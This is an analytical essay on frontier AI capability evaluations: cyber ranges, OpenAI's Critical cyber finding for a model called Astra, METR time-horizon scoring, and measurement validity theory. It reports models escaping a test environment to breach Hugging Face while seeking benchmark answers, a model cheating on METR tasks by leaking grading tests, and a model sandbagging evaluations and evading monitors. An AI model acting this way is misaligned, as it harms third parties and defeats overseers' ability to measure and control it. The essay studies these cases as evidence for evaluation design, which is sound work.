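AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended and vulnerable company systems once someone had given it network access. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems, and it listed the differences that make the range easier to attack than those systems. Anyone who extrapolates from the range to a defended network has to make an assumption about each difference.

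| Condition in the range | Assumption needed to expect similar success in a defended network |
|---|---|
| No active defenders | People who notice the attack would not stop it |
| No defensive tooling | The attack would work despite the usual security software |
| No penalty for actions that would trigger alerts | The model could avoid alerts, or finish before anybody acted on them |
| Access to the network already gained | The attacker has another way in |

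The third assumption is especially doubtful, because a model that loses nothing by setting off alarms has no reason to avoid them. Suppose a model completes 30 per cent of its attempts when nobody is watching, and that defenders in a real network have an independent 5 per cent chance of noticing and ending the attack at each of the 32 steps. The chance of going unnoticed throughout is 0.95³², or 19 per cent, so the success rate falls from 30 to about 6 per cent. With a 1 per cent chance of detection at each step, it would be about 22 per cent. The extrapolation therefore depends heavily on the detection rate per step, which the range was not built to measure.

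Other tests provide some evidence about how AI attackers perform against defenders. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) introduced a set of more realistic ranges in June and found that leading systems triggered honeypots (decoys planted to expose intruders), left warning signals under defensive pressure and gave unstable results from one run to the next. It concluded that they could not yet reliably carry out an attack from start to finish. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) used an AI agent as the defender and found that its effect depended on the scenario and on how well it defended. The attacking model was less stealthy than its instructions required, so the study probably overestimates how easily defenders would detect an attack.

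Adding defenders to a test creates a new problem, because the results may not generalize to other defenders. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) argue that assessments now probably need active defenders, because models have become too capable for simpler settings. They also warn that such tests cost much more and that the results depend on the defenders' skill. A score would then show how one model performed against one team, and evaluators would need to test against several teams to learn how far it holds for others.

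The assumption about access gives less protection than it seems to, because an attacker with a stolen password does not need the model to find a way in, and newer models can themselves find some ways in.

Like other easy tasks, an undefended range is more useful for ruling out danger than for establishing it. Now that models pass these ranges, AISI expects them to stop distinguishing between the most capable models, and is adding active defences to its own ranges.

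### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework ties safeguards to levels of capability. OpenAI first treated a model as "High" in cybersecurity in February 2026. The next level, "Critical", applies to a model that can do either of two things. The first is to find, without human help, unknown flaws of every severity in many critical real-world systems that are hardened (given extra protection against attack), and write working programs that exploit those flaws. The second is to plan and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

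On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a model still in development. It cited internal evaluations from the previous few days and expert opinion, but gave no scores and did not describe the tests. Outsiders could not have checked the finding, but it led only to more caution, on the same reasoning Anthropic had used for biology. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, so the gate began to restrict the developer itself well before any release.

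The restrictions delayed training and required extra computing power. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. It estimated that its new monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity being monitored. OpenAI took these measures in response to the finding on Astra and a break-in by other OpenAI models in July. Both concerned what a model might do inside the company as well as what a customer might do with it.

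On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI said that Astra met the Critical threshold, and this time it published results. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which asks a model to turn known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, into working attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published two days later, explains why that score is hard to interpret. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then used a different published flaw from its training data. The attack worked, so it earned credit even though it relied partly on memory. OpenAI therefore built a second set of 20 flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra did much better on these than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found two previously unknown flaws in the process.

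The most direct evidence came from tests on widely used software. OpenAI's experts set Astra a goal, supervised it for safety and gave it no ideas. After 29 hours it had a working attack on a browser, but the experts found that the version they had supplied lacked some of the official release's protections. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which it did in another 12 hours. Astra also gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account in no more than 12 hours.

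These tests need little extrapolation because they use the same software people use, and an exploit either runs or doesn't. There is more doubt about whether they satisfy the word "many" in the threshold, since OpenAI described only one browser and one operating system in any detail. It withheld the names of both to protect users whose systems might still have the flaws. The system card gives an indicative threshold for each of its biology tests, but no score at which a model becomes Critical in cybersecurity.

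Irregular, an outside security company that worked with OpenAI on the tests, found more mixed results. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware with no planted flaws, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Astra solved none of the seven challenges in the hardest class, though seven is too few to rule out a one-in-three success rate on similar challenges. The browser attack in Irregular's tests worked with a layer of protection switched off and would have needed a further step against an ordinary browser.

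OpenAI's experts reported that Astra can beat hardened targets, but Irregular did not report this, so the finding rests mainly on the developer's own account. The two organisations may mean different things by "hardened", or may have given the model different amounts of time. A developer's finding is more believable when it delays the developer's own product than when it clears it, though announcing extraordinary capability is also good publicity.

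Irregular's results on separate skills are relevant to the lack of defenders in AISI's tests. Astra succeeded in every attempt at simulated network attacks, up from 94 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and in 52 per cent of attempts at evasion, up from 51 per cent. The latest gains were therefore in skills that help on an undefended range, with almost no improvement in evasion, the skill that matters most against defenders.

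### A release that depends on safeguards

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. It had found the model capable of cyberattacks, so it could no longer argue that the model was safe because it lacked the ability. Its *Safety overview* (2026) relies on refusals, monitoring and improvements in the model's behaviour. The general version completes only 2.4 per cent of tasks that require a working demonstration of an exploit. Under Daybreak Blue, a form of access for people doing defensive security work, the model completes 92 per cent. OpenAI first limited advanced cyber work to a small group of testers and planned to extend Daybreak Blue later.

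This argument needs its own chain of inferences, from tests of the safeguards to what determined attackers could achieve against them. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in a set of jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's refusals, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra still failed to refuse about one in twelve, and attackers can try again. Classifiers and account monitoring add protection, but the refusal rate does not measure how well all the safeguards work together.

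OpenAI also tested whether Astra would attack on its own initiative, using decoys placed around the hardest tasks of a benchmark called ExploitGym. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went after the decoys in 56 per cent of tests, while Astra never did. However, the system card reports that Astra can underperform on evaluations without being detected when told to, and can sometimes evade monitors. This weakens any conclusion drawn from good behaviour, but not the Critical finding, because a model cannot fake a working exploit. On 9 September OpenAI added a statement to the system card that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

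On 29 September OpenAI added an appendix on "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra, so the finding about Astra's capability also applies to them. The evidence about the safeguards is harder to apply, because an agent that runs continuously works under different conditions from a chatbot that answers one request.

### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's tests led to an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had planned to measure such an outcome. On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed that it had caught and contained an attack by an autonomous AI agent, but it did not know whose agent it was. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that OpenAI identified its own models as the source five days later.

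The models were taking part in cybersecurity evaluations with reduced safeguards when they escaped their test environment, reached the internet and entered other organisations' systems. OpenAI attributed the incident mainly to an internal research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol and said Astra was not involved. Fortune (2026) reported that the agents were looking for answers that would help them pass ExploitGym, and a Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's report said the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

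A pass obtained this way would be worthless as a score, but the attempt to cheat was better evidence of dangerous capability than an honest pass would have been, because the agents attacked a real company's working system without being given access to it or told to attack it. Two of the assumptions in AISI's extrapolation are that an attacker has a way in and that real security measures won't stop the attack. Both held in this case, at least long enough for the agents to damage the company's security.

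The breach therefore refutes any claim that OpenAI's models at the time could not break into a real company's systems under those conditions. It doesn't show that the research model was Critical, because that would depend on whether Hugging Face's systems counted as hardened, and OpenAI does not specify in its threshold how much protection that takes.

The breach doesn't show how often such breakouts happen, either. To estimate that, OpenAI would need to know how many comparable runs took place, how many involved an attempt to break out, and how many successes it missed. The 56 per cent figure for GPT-5.6 Sol comes from a later simulation with the hardest tasks and planted decoys, so it estimates behaviour only in that simulation. The breach also can't show what another model is unable to do. AISI's public reports describe no comparable incident for Claude Mythos Preview, but AISI tested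 it in isolated simulations, where it had no outside company to attack.

Based on tests it ran afterwards, OpenAI believes the safeguards on its products at the time would have prevented the breach. That may be right, and the incident cannot refute it because those safeguards were not in place.

### Why silence is weak evidence

One incident can refute an inability claim, but a period without incidents barely supports one. Let p be the chance that a capable model would cause an incident during some period, and d the chance that somebody would detect it and trace it to the model. The chance of hearing nothing from a capable model is:

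1 − p × d

If a model lacks the capability, the probability of receiving no reports is 1, ignoring false reports. With p at 0.3 and d at 0.5, it is 0.85 if the model is capable. Someone who started at 50 per cent and receives no reports should therefore lower the probability that the model is capable only to 46 per cent. Safeguards that reduce p to 0.03 make deployment safer, but they also make the absence of reports less informative, so that it lowers the probability only from 50 to 49.6 per cent.

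The July breach suggests that d was well below 1. OpenAI had not monitored every training and test run that used tools. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were breaking out of test environments, and that its agents had entered other third-party environments. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a think-tank commentary, says that OpenAI discovered one earlier episode because it caused an outage. An episode that broke nothing might have gone unnoticed. The commentary also notes that other frontier models were later found to have escaped controlled cyber evaluations.

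Detection may have improved, because OpenAI now requires monitoring of all training and evaluation with tools for models at Sol's level or above. A year without detected incidents would be somewhat better evidence under that system than before it. But attackers outside the company have good reason to hide which model they used, and a victim may find the intrusion without learning that AI was involved.

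Developers can still learn from the incidents they do find. OpenAI based its decoy tests on this one, much as a licensing exam might include a question based on a mistake from practice. The breach also made realistic testing harder to justify. Evaluators have to reduce a model's safeguards to see its full capability, and the agents broke out under those conditions. CSIS argues that after such failures of containment, safe tests should not reproduce real settings perfectly. For Astra, OpenAI used an updated version of ExploitGym that stays offline throughout each run, which protects other companies but makes the test less like the connected systems an attacker would face.

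## The gate for automated AI research

AI developers also test whether a model could take over the work of developing AI. They worry that models that build better models could make capabilities grow faster and make the results harder for people to understand and control. Faster research is good for business, so developers want this outcome and can try to measure it as it happens, whereas nobody may bring about the outcome of a weapons gate in order to measure it. But most of the evidence is inside the company and arrives after the model is in use, and AI is only one of several things that speed up progress.

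Anthropic's threshold is a sustained doubling in the pace of AI progress that is attributable to AI. In the system card for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, Anthropic found that the model did not cross this threshold and was not close to substituting for the company's research scientists and engineers. In September, it found that Claude Opus 5.5 did not cross the threshold either. Evaluators can support the claim about substitution by testing what a model can do, but the claim about acceleration also requires them to measure the pace of AI progress and justify whether they attribute any acceleration to AI.

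### Measuring the pace

Plotting the general capability of new models against their release dates can show whether progress is accelerating. The Epoch Capabilities Index measures general capability by combining many benchmarks into one score. When Anthropic added Claude Mythos Preview to the plot in April 2026, the line bent upwards. Progress had become 1.86 times as fast if the bend began with Claude Opus 4.5, and 4.28 times as fast if it began with Claude Opus 4.6, so whether the pace had doubled depended on the starting point. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an outside summary of the results, Anthropic accepted that the bend was real but attributed it to advances by human researchers. The finding that the model was below the threshold therefore depended on that attribution.

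Anthropic may well be right. Epoch AI found that the best score on the index began to grow 90 per cent faster in April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. So a new training method can nearly double the pace by itself. But outsiders have little way to check how much of the work behind Mythos Preview was done by people.

The index is also slow to show a change. Epoch's 95 per cent interval for Google's Gemini 3 Pro runs from 151.5 to 158.4, a range of almost seven points. Before the bend, the best score had been rising by about 15.5 points a year. If that pace doubled, the extra gain after three months would be about four points, which is less than the uncertainty about a single model. The slope also reflects the work that went into building the latest model, not what that model will contribute to the next one. A gate has to open or close before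 that contribution shows up in the index, so evaluators also test models directly.

### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon is the best-known of these tests. METR gives a model software tasks of very different lengths, where a task's length is the time it takes a skilled person. Understanding AI, a newsletter, explains that METR hired programmers and timed them. One task, speeding up a program that tests trading strategies, takes a person about eight hours. METR then records how often the model succeeds at each length and fits a curve:

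chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, b is how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50 per cent time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. If b is 1 and h is eight hours, the model completes 80 per cent of two-hour tasks, 50 per cent of eight-hour tasks and 20 per cent of 32-hour tasks.

The horizon puts very different models on one scale, from about two seconds for GPT-2 to about three hours for GPT-5. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that the horizon does not measure how long a model can keep running. A model may finish an eight-hour task in minutes. An eight-hour horizon also doesn't mean that the model can replace a person for eight hours, since it fails half of the tasks of that length.

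### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same basic set-up. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one case, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret grading tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

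The horizon depends on how METR treats those attempts. The last column below is an illustration that uses the formula with b set to 1, not METR's data.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated horizon | 95% interval | Implied success on 16-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | 41% |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | 82% |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given | Over 94% |

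METR usually counts attempts in which the model cheated as failures. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, this rule puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. The rule makes sense if the score is meant to measure how much useful work the model would do as it is, because a research result obtained by reading the answer is worthless. But a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to do it honestly, in which case the rule understates its capability. In a gate for dangerous capability, understating what a model can do is more harmful than overstating it.

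Counting the attempts as successes has the opposite fault, since a model that finds a hidden answer may not have been able to work it out. Discarding them left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It also believes that the wording of the prompts and tasks can affect how much a model cheats, so the score may depend partly on the instructions.

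### Too few long tasks

The estimates are so far apart partly because METR's suite has few tasks near the top of its range, with only 5 of 228 taking a person 16 hours or longer. On the illustrative curve, a model with a 71-hour horizon would complete about 4.1 of five 16-hour tasks, and one with a 270-hour horizon about 4.7. Five such tasks are too few to distinguish these models reliably, even though one horizon is nearly four times the other.

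Running the same five tasks more often would barely reduce the uncertainty, because the generalizability formula divides task-related error by the number of tasks, not attempts. METR would need new tasks, and a skilled programmer would have to spend days on each one to measure how long it takes. With the existing tasks, the interval for the discarded-attempts estimate is so wide that its upper end is 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

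METR has since tried a measure that does not need human completion times. *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse*, a newsletter issue from DeepLearning.AI, describes this measure, the "expenditure horizon", as the cost above which an AI agent becomes more expensive than people for the same problem. METR tried it on a public contest to speed up the training of a small language model, in which people had achieved improvements of about 1 per cent at an estimated $2,500 each. With budgets of up to $10,000, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 gained 1 to 1.5 per cent. The contest is real AI development work, so applying the results to AI research takes less extrapolation. However, it is a single contest with an exact score, which much research lacks.

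### From set tasks to open questions

Researchers often have to decide what would count as an answer, whereas a programming task comes with a goal and a way to tell whether the program works. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents could make that decision. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about how to control the personas of language models, and the other was about how to detect a change in the data given to a certain type of model. The agents had six days, $3,000 of model use and access to powerful processors for experiments. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the results as conference reviewers.

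They rejected both papers, which scored 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering without help, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing crashing machines. This was better than expected, since most of the colleagues Kirgis et al. surveyed beforehand had thought the agents would get stuck on errors they could not fix.

The agents failed at judging what to do next. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other rejected six approaches within 14 hours on weak evidence, then argued that no solution existed. When an AI reviewer gave them repeated negative verdicts, both added caveats instead of starting again. Each finished with more than half of its model budget unspent.

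To check whether the software around the model was to blame, Kirgis and colleagues repeated one question with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own coding tool. Sol found a real dataset, whereas Opus had mostly used artificial ones, but it used its whole budget in just over two days and made many of the same mistakes. Sol's time horizon might be 11 hours or 270, but in either case the score did not carry over to this kind of work.

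Two questions are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had their own views on how to answer the questions. No human team attempted the questions under the same limits, so the study compares six days of an agent's work with months of a researcher's. The team discloses that some of its core members are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. Kirgis and colleagues could not test Anthropic's strongest model because Anthropic had restricted what the model would do in frontier AI research. Still, the scores were low enough that a somewhat kinder reviewer would probably have rejected the papers too.

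The study is good evidence against inferring research ability from engineering ability. It is weaker evidence that AI cannot accelerate AI development, because Kirgis and colleagues concede that nobody knows how much of that development is open-ended. A company might make most of its progress by improving well-defined measures, which agents already do well. The inability claim would then rest on agents failing at open-ended research, which isn't necessary for accelerating development.

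### Measures of work inside companies

Developers can also measure how much of their own work AI does. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) does this with an R&D Automation Index, which rates pieces of work on a scale devised by Epoch AI, from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the second-highest level, "leads", AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Claude did at least large chunks of the task in more than 90 per cent of the work, and was fully autonomous in none of it.

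Anthropic's own models made the ratings. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the index is a prototype built from internal records such as Slack messages. A model that misjudges how much help another model needed will bias the figure, and the records may leave out conversations in which people corrected the other model. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work. Anthropic also acknowledges that there is no standard method.

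Even a perfect index would measure Claude's share of the work, not how fast the work gets done. Suppose people complete 100 tasks a month, and Claude leads 35 more that nobody would otherwise have done. Claude's share is 35 out of 135, or 26 per cent, but it has replaced nobody and the important work may be no faster. The same 26 per cent could come from Claude taking over tasks that had been delaying the rest of the work.

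OpenAI has offered less to examine. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) states that none of the three models reached OpenAI's "High" level for AI self-improvement. In the same month, OpenAI advertised that Sol had helped train Luna, one of the two smaller models, and had saved the company's researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues point out that the 81-page card doesn't mention this. A task from the company's own research is closer to the outcome than any benchmark, but a success that the company selects for an announcement doesn't show how often such attempts fail.

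Counts of code are easier to collect. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that each engineer was merging about eight times as much code as before, while staff estimated that their output had increased about fourfold. These two figures differ by a factor of two, and neither measures how much faster the models improved.

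### What a pull request count can show

The best study of such counts, *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), comes from a company that sells customer-support software. It covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests (proposed code changes) from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer.

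Output per active developer eventually rose to 2.09 times its earlier level, but AI did not necessarily cause all of the increase. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, allowing for changes that affected everybody in the same month. Their main estimate is that AI use at its April 2026 level multiplied output by 1.46. The average effect of adopting AI, which includes developers who had only just started, was an increase of 42 per cent in their simplest model and 22 per cent after allowing for the month-to-month changes. Comparing adopters only with developers who had not yet adopted gave 14 per cent, which was not clearly different from zero, but they think this method understates an effect that grows with use. They could not separate the effects of successive model releases, because an invented release date in August 2025 showed as large an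 effect as the real ones.

This study had detailed usage records, a known start date and 113 developers who never adopted the tools, yet reasonable methods gave quite different answers. An AI company where AI is involved in more than 90 per cent of the work has almost nobody left to compare with, so its estimate of how much AI contributes will rest on weaker evidence.

As pull requests increased, the number each reviewer handled doubled, and the share that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent. Developers did not reverse changes more often, which is some evidence that quality held up. But He and colleagues call their measure only a proxy for productivity, and they did not try to measure what the extra code achieved. People can dispute this outcome measure, as they can ratings of lawyers by their colleagues.

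### Output is not acceleration

Checking code is an example of a general limit known as Amdahl's law, which Anthropic says it has run into itself. If a share s of a project's time becomes k times as fast, the whole project speeds up by:

1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

If writing code takes 40 per cent of a project's time and AI makes it ten times as fast, the project runs 1.56 times as fast. Even if writing code took no time, the project would run only 1.67 times as fast. To double the pace, AI would have to speed up work that takes at least half of the project's time.

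Cunningham and eight other economists use simple models to work out what this means for AI research in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), which two of them introduce in a post for METR (2026). They complain that people define recursive self-improvement in very different ways, which causes much confusion. According to Kirgis and colleagues, the paper separates "broad" from "narrow" AI capabilities and considers what follows if only narrow ones speed up. A count of code or pull requests measures a narrow speed-up. Inferring faster AI progress from that requires knowing what happens to the remaining work, and the paper calls for more data on this.

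Research also needs computing power for experiments, which extra labour doesn't supply. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) focuses on how far labour can stand in for computing power, which economists call the elasticity of substitution. The table uses a standard formula of the kind the paper uses, with equal weights for the two inputs and computing power held fixed. The numbers are only illustrative.

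| Elasticity of substitution | Pace of progress with 4 times the research labour | With 40 times |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (poor substitutes) | 1.6 times | 1.95 times |
| 1 | 2 times | 6.3 times |
| 2 (good substitutes) | 2.25 times | 13.4 times |

A fourfold increase in labour is below Anthropic's threshold in the top row, exactly meets it in the middle row and exceeds it in the bottom row. In the top row, no amount of labour could double the pace.

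Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times the productivity gain it was seeing, or about 40 times normal productivity if staff were right about a fourfold gain. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI risk research organisation Redwood Research, argues that this is far too high and suggests that making researchers about five times as fast would be enough. If so, a real fourfold gain would put Anthropic near its threshold. Redwood acknowledges that its figure is a guess, but Anthropic's finding also depends on a conversion from productivity to progress that has not yet been tested against outcomes.

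### What METR's judgments rested on

METR believes that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and does not meet OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement. It based this conclusion on benchmark results that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, which together suggested that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. The time horizon could not support the conclusion because one version of it was above the measurable range.

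That inference is sensible, but it assumes there has been no sudden jump, and the gate exists partly to detect such jumps. OpenAI also had the right to approve METR's post before publication. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, and warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

METR had been much stricter with Anthropic seven weeks earlier. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examined the argument that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of this kind. Most of Anthropic's automated tests no longer distinguished between models, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether the model could, with modest improvements to its tools, replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The lowest answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 per cent, so an employee who thought the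 chance was 45 per cent would have given the same answer as one who thought it was zero.

Five of the 16 first gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model. One never directly answered the question, though Anthropic counted that person among those who thought the model fell short. METR did not find signs of strong pressure, but following up only the worrying answers can move the result in only one direction. Based on its own randomized trials, METR also doubts that staff can judge how much AI helps them. One trial found that experienced programmers worked 19 per cent more slowly with early-2025 AI tools.

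METR's most important objection is to the decision, because ruling out full automation does not rule out the danger. Research could become far faster without full automation if AI ran all the experiments and people only chose the direction. METR's own conclusion about Sol has the same gap, because it addresses full automation and OpenAI's highest threshold but not a doubling of the pace of research.

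### Outcome data and the decision

METR nonetheless agreed that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk. Besides its own tests, it relied on the model having been in public use for months without any credible report that it was automating a field of science. The lack of reports is evidence here because a company that had automated its research would find that hard to conceal and would often want to announce it. The same argument doesn't work for weapons, because attackers hide what they are doing.

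The formula for the probability of silence after a cyber release, 1 − p × d, also applies here. If a capable model had a 90 per cent chance of being used to automate a field (p), and outsiders had a 90 per cent chance of hearing about it (d), the probability of silence would be only 19 per cent. Someone who initially thought there was a 50 per cent chance that the model was capable should lower that to 16 per cent after silence. With the figures used for cyberattacks, the probability fell only to 46 per cent. The claim that a model cannot replace researchers is therefore better supported than any comparable claim about biological weapons, but the support comes after release and helps mainly with the next decision.

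The absence of reports is much weaker evidence against a doubling of the pace. A company could double its pace gradually, with no single event to report, and might want to keep this from competitors. The existing outcome data have not settled the matter either. Whether the capability index rose by more than the threshold depends on the starting point, and Anthropic's conversion from productivity to progress differs from Redwood's by about a factor of eight. In this respect, the gate has weaker support than OpenAI's finding that Astra is Critical in cybersecurity, which was based on successful attacks.

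Developers could improve on this by running a randomized experiment, which would be legal and safe here but not in biosecurity. A company could randomly assign some research teams to work with an older model for two months and compare what they achieve with the results of the other teams. Because the teams share code and ideas, the comparison would probably understate the newer model's effect. It also wouldn't show how much the teams' gains speed up overall progress. The experiment would slow some of the company's research, so the company may be reluctant to run it unless an outside evaluator asks. Anthropic plans to give independent evaluators access to its internal systems and data, and METR has recommended tracking how efficiently new algorithms use computing power and how much companies spend on each input to research.

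## Whether construct evidence can stand in for outcomes

When evaluators cannot run an experiment on the outcome they want to prevent, they usually reason from a model's abilities. If a model does badly on planning exercises, for example, they conclude that it is poor at planning and therefore could not organise an attack. Construct evidence supports the first inference, from scores to ability. Measurement theorists disagree about how much this evidence can establish, partly because they disagree about what validity is.

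### Argument or truth

Kane treats validity as a property of an interpretation of scores, and people can interpret the same scores in several ways. If a test asks questions about short passages, they can take the scores as a measure of skill at answering such questions, of reading comprehension, of verbal aptitude or of intelligence. Kane thinks the narrowest interpretation is likely to be the most solid, though perhaps the least interesting. Each broader one adds assumptions and so needs more evidence.

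Evaluators can justify modest claims without outcome data. For example, they need little beyond accurate scoring to support the claim "The model failed these 40 planning exercises under these conditions." But that claim alone isn't enough to decide whether to release a model. A deployment gate depends on a broader claim, such as "The model cannot plan an attack," which needs much more support.

The psychologist Samuel Messick defined validity as an overall judgment of how well evidence and theory support both the conclusions and the actions that people base on scores. Under the 1985 professional standards, the right kind of evidence depended on the question and the context. In a 1988 passage that Kane quotes, Messick objected that this flexibility lets test developers rely on one kind of evidence alone, such as content evidence, as if it were the whole of validity. He added that a pessimist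 might call current practice "blatant hypocrisy", because the profession endorsed a unified view of validity but kept relying on limited evidence.

Gate designers have a better excuse than most for lacking outcome data, since they cannot get it. But they face the same danger, because the evidence they can get may come to look sufficient just because there is no other. Shepard (2016) thinks Kane's method helps here because it sets priorities among the claims to investigate. Center for Assessment's *Exploring Validity Theory in Practice* (2022) also finds the approach useful, but says that neither the professional standards nor most leading theorists explain how to weigh the pieces of evidence together. It quotes Lee Cronbach, who wrote in 1971 that construct validation is never complete. Because a release decision has a date, someone has to make it while the validation is still incomplete.

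Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) argue in *The Concept of Validity* that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. A thermometer is valid because heat makes the liquid in it expand, whatever anybody has argued about it. They think this whole discussion is about the wrong thing, because an argument can convince every expert even if the attribute doesn't exist.

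*Truth and evidence in validity theory* (2013) illustrates this with phlogiston, a substance that eighteenth-century chemists thought burning materials gave off. The evidence for their measurements was strong at the time, so their interpretation seems valid under Kane's definition. But phlogiston does not exist, so they cannot have measured it. *Whose consensus is it anyway?* adds that an interpretation can be justifiable without involving measurement. For example, an insurer may have good reason to treat a postcode as a sign of accident risk, although the postcode doesn't measure anything about the driver.

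Kane replied in 2013 that talk of truth "seems hollow" in many testing situations, including most high-stakes ones. A licensing board has to act on the evidence it has. His account also leaves room for error, since he wrote in 1990 that an interpretation is never proven and is always open to new challenges. The chemists' interpretation would therefore have lost its validity when phlogiston was found not to exist. Awkwardly, this implies that their measurements were valid for a time and then became invalid without any change in the instruments or materials.

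Newton, in *The importance of ideas*, finds both definitions odd, because theorists could call the strength of an argument just that, and saying that a test validly measures an attribute adds nothing to saying that it measures it. Much of the dispute seems to be about the word "validity". Freiesleben and Zezulka treat the two accounts as complementary, since one describes what successful measurement is and the other describes how people can know they have achieved it.

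Evaluators can only check the argument, so in practice they have to work as Kane recommends. But the definition from Borsboom et al. is a good guide to what the argument must establish, which is that a difference in ability would have changed the score. If a model hides what it can do, its score will be low whether or not it has the ability, so the test fails this condition however carefully the developer has argued for it.

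### Claims about a criterion and claims about a construct

To judge how ambitious a claim is, *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a criterion, which people can measure directly, from a construct, which they cannot. Accuracy on the questions in a particular algebra textbook is a criterion, and mathematical reasoning is a construct.

Suppose a system solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Salaudeen and colleagues consider it reasonable to infer that the system can also answer textbook math questions, because both draw on similar techniques. The claim that it reasons as well as a human expert needs much stronger evidence, since human reasoning includes common sense and adaptability, which Olympiad problems barely test. In general, evaluators need more evidence the further their claim goes beyond what they measured.

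They also ask whether a claim links two measurable things directly or through a construct. A successful attack is a criterion in their sense because people could observe one, even though nobody may carry one out. When OpenAI had a model attack a real browser, it inferred real-world capability more or less directly. Evaluators of biological risk mostly have to go through a construct, such as an ability, and then show both that the scores reflect that ability and that it affects the outcome.

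### A network of relations

An evaluator cannot show that scores reflect an ability without defining that ability. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) argues that Kane's approach gives too little help with the definition. Kane's approach deals with what follows from a score, and people can argue about what follows from "reasoning" without agreeing on what it means. Reynolds designed his check on the links between studies to work without a definition of the construct, but an evaluator who wants to rely on the construct needs one.

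Freiesleben takes his answer from Cronbach and Paul Meehl, who proposed in 1955 that a construct gets its meaning from a nomological network, a set of stated relations between the construct, other constructs and observable things. Theorists state in advance which measures should rise together and which should be unrelated, then check. Strong correlations where the theory predicts them are convergent evidence, and weak correlations where it predicts none are discriminant evidence.

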